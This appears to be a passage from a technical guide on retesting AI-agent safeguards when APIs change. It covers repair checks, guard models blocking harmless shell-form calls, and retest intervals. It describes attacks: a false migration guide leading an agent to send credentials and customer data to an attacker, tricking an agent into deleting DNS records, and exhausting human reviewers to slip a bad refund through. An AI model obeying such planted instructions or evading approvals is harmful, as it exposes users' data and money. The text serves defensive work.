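A model can write the extra inputs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, received the release note and the requirement but not the program being repaired. With up to three of its inputs per task, the share of wrong repairs that passed fell to 7.0%. The share was higher, at 15.7%, when the check used only the inputs that the model had marked as still requiring the old output, because the model had wrongly excluded many of the inputs that revealed the change.

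In another experiment, three models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The table covers wrong programs that ran without errors on a typical input.

| Model that wrote the program | Wrong programs | Passed the check with typical inputs | Passed with the release-note input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

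GPT-5.6 Luna made fewer mistakes than the other two, but the added input caught a much smaller share of them. With only 23 wrong programs, the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a team shouldn't drop the check just because a strong model made the repair.

One release-note input tests only one point of the changed behaviour, so several inputs are better. The researchers also created 297 wrong programs whose output matched the old program's on typical inputs. The release-note input missed 31 of these and the model's inputs missed 24, but both missed only 10.

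Chen and colleagues also describe six tasks from a web-API benchmark. In three of them, the repaired code completed the request but failed the benchmark's check. These tasks required the program to sign in again, but the code reused an old credential, which the simulated server accepted. Six tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a safeguard test in a similarly lax environment would miss the same fault.

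The study took its expected outputs from the old program running on the old software. A safeguard team can do the same only while the old API version still works, so it should save that version's responses to its tests before the end date. A person should then decide which differences between the old and new versions' responses the announcement explains.

Some migrations change the sequence of calls a task requires. Until June 30, 2026, Cloudflare's customers could change the type of a DNS record with an ordinary update. Now they have to delete the record and create a new one. A safeguard that blocks every DELETE call would stop this harmless task. Allowing the agent to delete DNS records is a quick fix, but an attacker could then take a website offline by having the agent delete a record without replacing it. A safer fix is a single tool that saves the old record, asks for approval, makes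 both calls, and restores the old record if the second call fails.

A migration can also change how the agent writes a call, for example if the team replaces a retired tool with one that runs shell commands. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether this affects guards, the AI models that approve or block proposed calls. They rewrote the same actions as Python code and as shell commands, and gave them to eleven guards. For four of the five guards built for agents, the share of harmless calls blocked on one benchmark rose by 21 to 47 percentage points when the calls were shell commands. TS-Guard's share, for example, rose from 7.8% to 29%. The fifth, StepGuard, hardly changed, and neither did frontier models used as guards. A short program that converted the commands back to their original form removed the effect, but it would not work on arbitrary agent-written code.

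The retest should include ordinary requests as well as attacks. Blocking harmless calls doesn't lose money directly, but a team may turn off a guard that suddenly blocks a quarter of its ordinary work.

### Reading the result

*AgentAssay* (2026) presents a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs. The method repeats each test and reaches one of three verdicts, which a safeguard team could label pass, fail, and too few runs to tell. If 60 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. With 300 such runs, the limit falls to about 1%. However, running one attack five times is less informative than running five different attacks.

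Extra runs are usually cheap. The *AgentAssay* experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each, so 300 similar runs would cost about $9. Long tasks on a large model would cost more, but engineers' time would probably still be the larger expense.

Qian and colleagues recommend reporting the share of safety checks passed before and after a change, along with the ratio between the two. The ratio alone can look reassuring. If the safeguard stopped 60 of 60 attacks in March and stops 57 now, it has kept 95% of its earlier performance, but three attacks can now take money from the shop.

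The team restores the old permission if the safeguard stops all the old attacks and the new cases written for the change. If only refunds through POST /payments/refunds fail the test, the team can block that endpoint and leave the old one open. If it can't find a limit within which the tests pass, it withdraws the permission to pay refunds.

### What to do with a false signal

Both specifications treat the Sunset and Deprecation headers as hints, but a wrong date is less dangerous than a false migration address. Wilde warns that a linked page may contain instructions for moving to new addresses, and that clients should check that these instructions are authentic and apply only to resources within their scope, because otherwise the instructions could "hijack" resources. In the refund example, a false migration guide could lead the agent to send its credentials and the customers' details to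 an attacker's server.

Dalal and Wilde also tell developers to verify linked documentation, and warn that a link may not be secure unless it arrived over HTTPS. HTTPS encrypts the link on its way to the client, but that doesn't help if an attacker has edited the provider's documentation or controls a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

API Evangelist's *Deprecation Sunset Headers* praises machine-readable dates because they let clients and agents plan migrations before an endpoint disappears. Planning is harmless, and an agent could usefully draft the change, but it should not switch endpoints on its own. The gateway should block a replacement address, like any other unknown address, until a person has confirmed it with the provider and the safeguard has passed its tests there.

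A signal may therefore start a test or tighten a permission, but never loosen one. A false alarm then leads to some testing and perhaps a few hours of approvals. If signals could loosen permissions, a false one could cost the shop as much as the agent can pay out.

Someone who can insert false headers could exploit this rule to keep every refund waiting for approval, wear out the reviewers, and then slip a bad refund past them. To limit this risk, the team can combine repeated signals into one retest and ask the provider about any signal that appears in only one place.

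### The fallback retest

Some safety-relevant changes arrive with no signal, so the team also needs a fallback retest at fixed intervals, regardless of signals. The interval determines how long an unannounced change can go unnoticed.

Suppose an API has L safety-relevant changes a year, and signals announce a share r of them in time for a retest. That leaves L(1 − r) unannounced changes a year. With a fallback retest every T years, an unannounced change waits between zero and T for the next one, or T/2 on average. Multiplying the yearly number by the average wait gives the mean number of unnoticed changes at any moment:

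mean unnoticed changes = L(1 − r)T/2

The table uses L = 6 and r = 0.3. Both numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

| Interval | Calculation | Mean unnoticed changes | Share of the year with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 × 0.7 × (30/365) / 2 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 90 days | 6 × 0.7 × (90/365) / 2 | 0.52 | 38% |

The last column also assumes that changes arrive independently. With a 90-day interval, the agent would spend more than four months of the year working with at least one untested change.

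The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Changes are equally likely at any time of year.
- The team handles every announced change before it takes effect.
- Retests triggered by signals never reveal an unannounced change. In practice some will, which lowers the average.
- Every fallback retest catches every change that has happened since the last one.

The last assumption is the most optimistic. If each retest had an independent 80% chance of catching a given change, the averages would rise by half, to 0.26 and 0.78. But the chances are not independent, because a test suite with no case for bulk refunds will miss them every time, so the team should add new attacks to each fallback retest. Between retests, the team can catch some unannounced changes by comparing saved API descriptions and sending live probe calls with known results.

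A team can estimate r from its own history. It lists the safety-relevant changes it found through incidents, failed retests and probes, and counts how many had a signal that came early enough. The list excludes changes the team knows about only from changelogs, because including them would push r towards 1. A changelog entry that appeared after the change took effect counts as a miss. The list also lacks changes that nobody has found, so the true L is probably higher than the estimate and the true r may be lower.

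Suppose the team finds ten such changes in 20 months, or six a year, and signals announced three of them. The estimate of r is 0.3, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.60. With 90-day retests, the mean number of unnoticed changes would be between 0.29 and 0.66. With 30-day retests, it would be at most 0.22, even if r were only 0.11. The team can therefore shorten the interval for high-risk actions without waiting for a better estimate.
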